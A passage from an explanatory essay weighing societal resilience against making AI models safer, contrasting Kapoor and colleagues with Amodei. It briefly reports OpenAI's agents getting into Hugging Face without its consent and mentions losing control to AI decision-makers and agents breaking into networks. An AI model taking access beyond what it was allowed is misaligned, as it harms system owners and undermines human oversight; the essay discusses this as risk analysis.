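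An earlier paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), made a similar case. It noted that many existing approaches focus on finding and restricting harmful capabilities, and it proposed a repeating cycle through which society could adapt to harmful capabilities that spread anyway. Its examples included losing control to AI decision-makers.

The argument for resilience is strongest where the threat is a collapse of services. Backup payment systems and engineers who can work without AI would save lives whatever caused the collapse, and they can be funded before the debate about misalignment is settled. The same reasoning supports disease monitoring and vaccine factories.

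The claim that organisations change slowly is less reassuring. It fits finance, where banks were still cautious about giving agents authority in early 2026. But a virus can spread however slowly companies adopt AI, and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without its consent. Kapoor and colleagues also report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by the best AI agents, which is some evidence against very rapid self-improvement. It is weak evidence about either pathway, though, because an agent could help an attacker or break into a network without being able to write a publishable paper.

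Kapoor and colleagues agree with Amodei that slowing the pace of change can buy valuable time, and resilience takes a long time to build. The 100-day vaccine target, for instance, is still out of reach in many areas more than six years after COVID-19 appeared. The two sides disagree mainly about which work is most urgent. Amodei would use the extra time chiefly to make models safer, while Kapoor and colleagues would use more of it to prepare for unsafe models.
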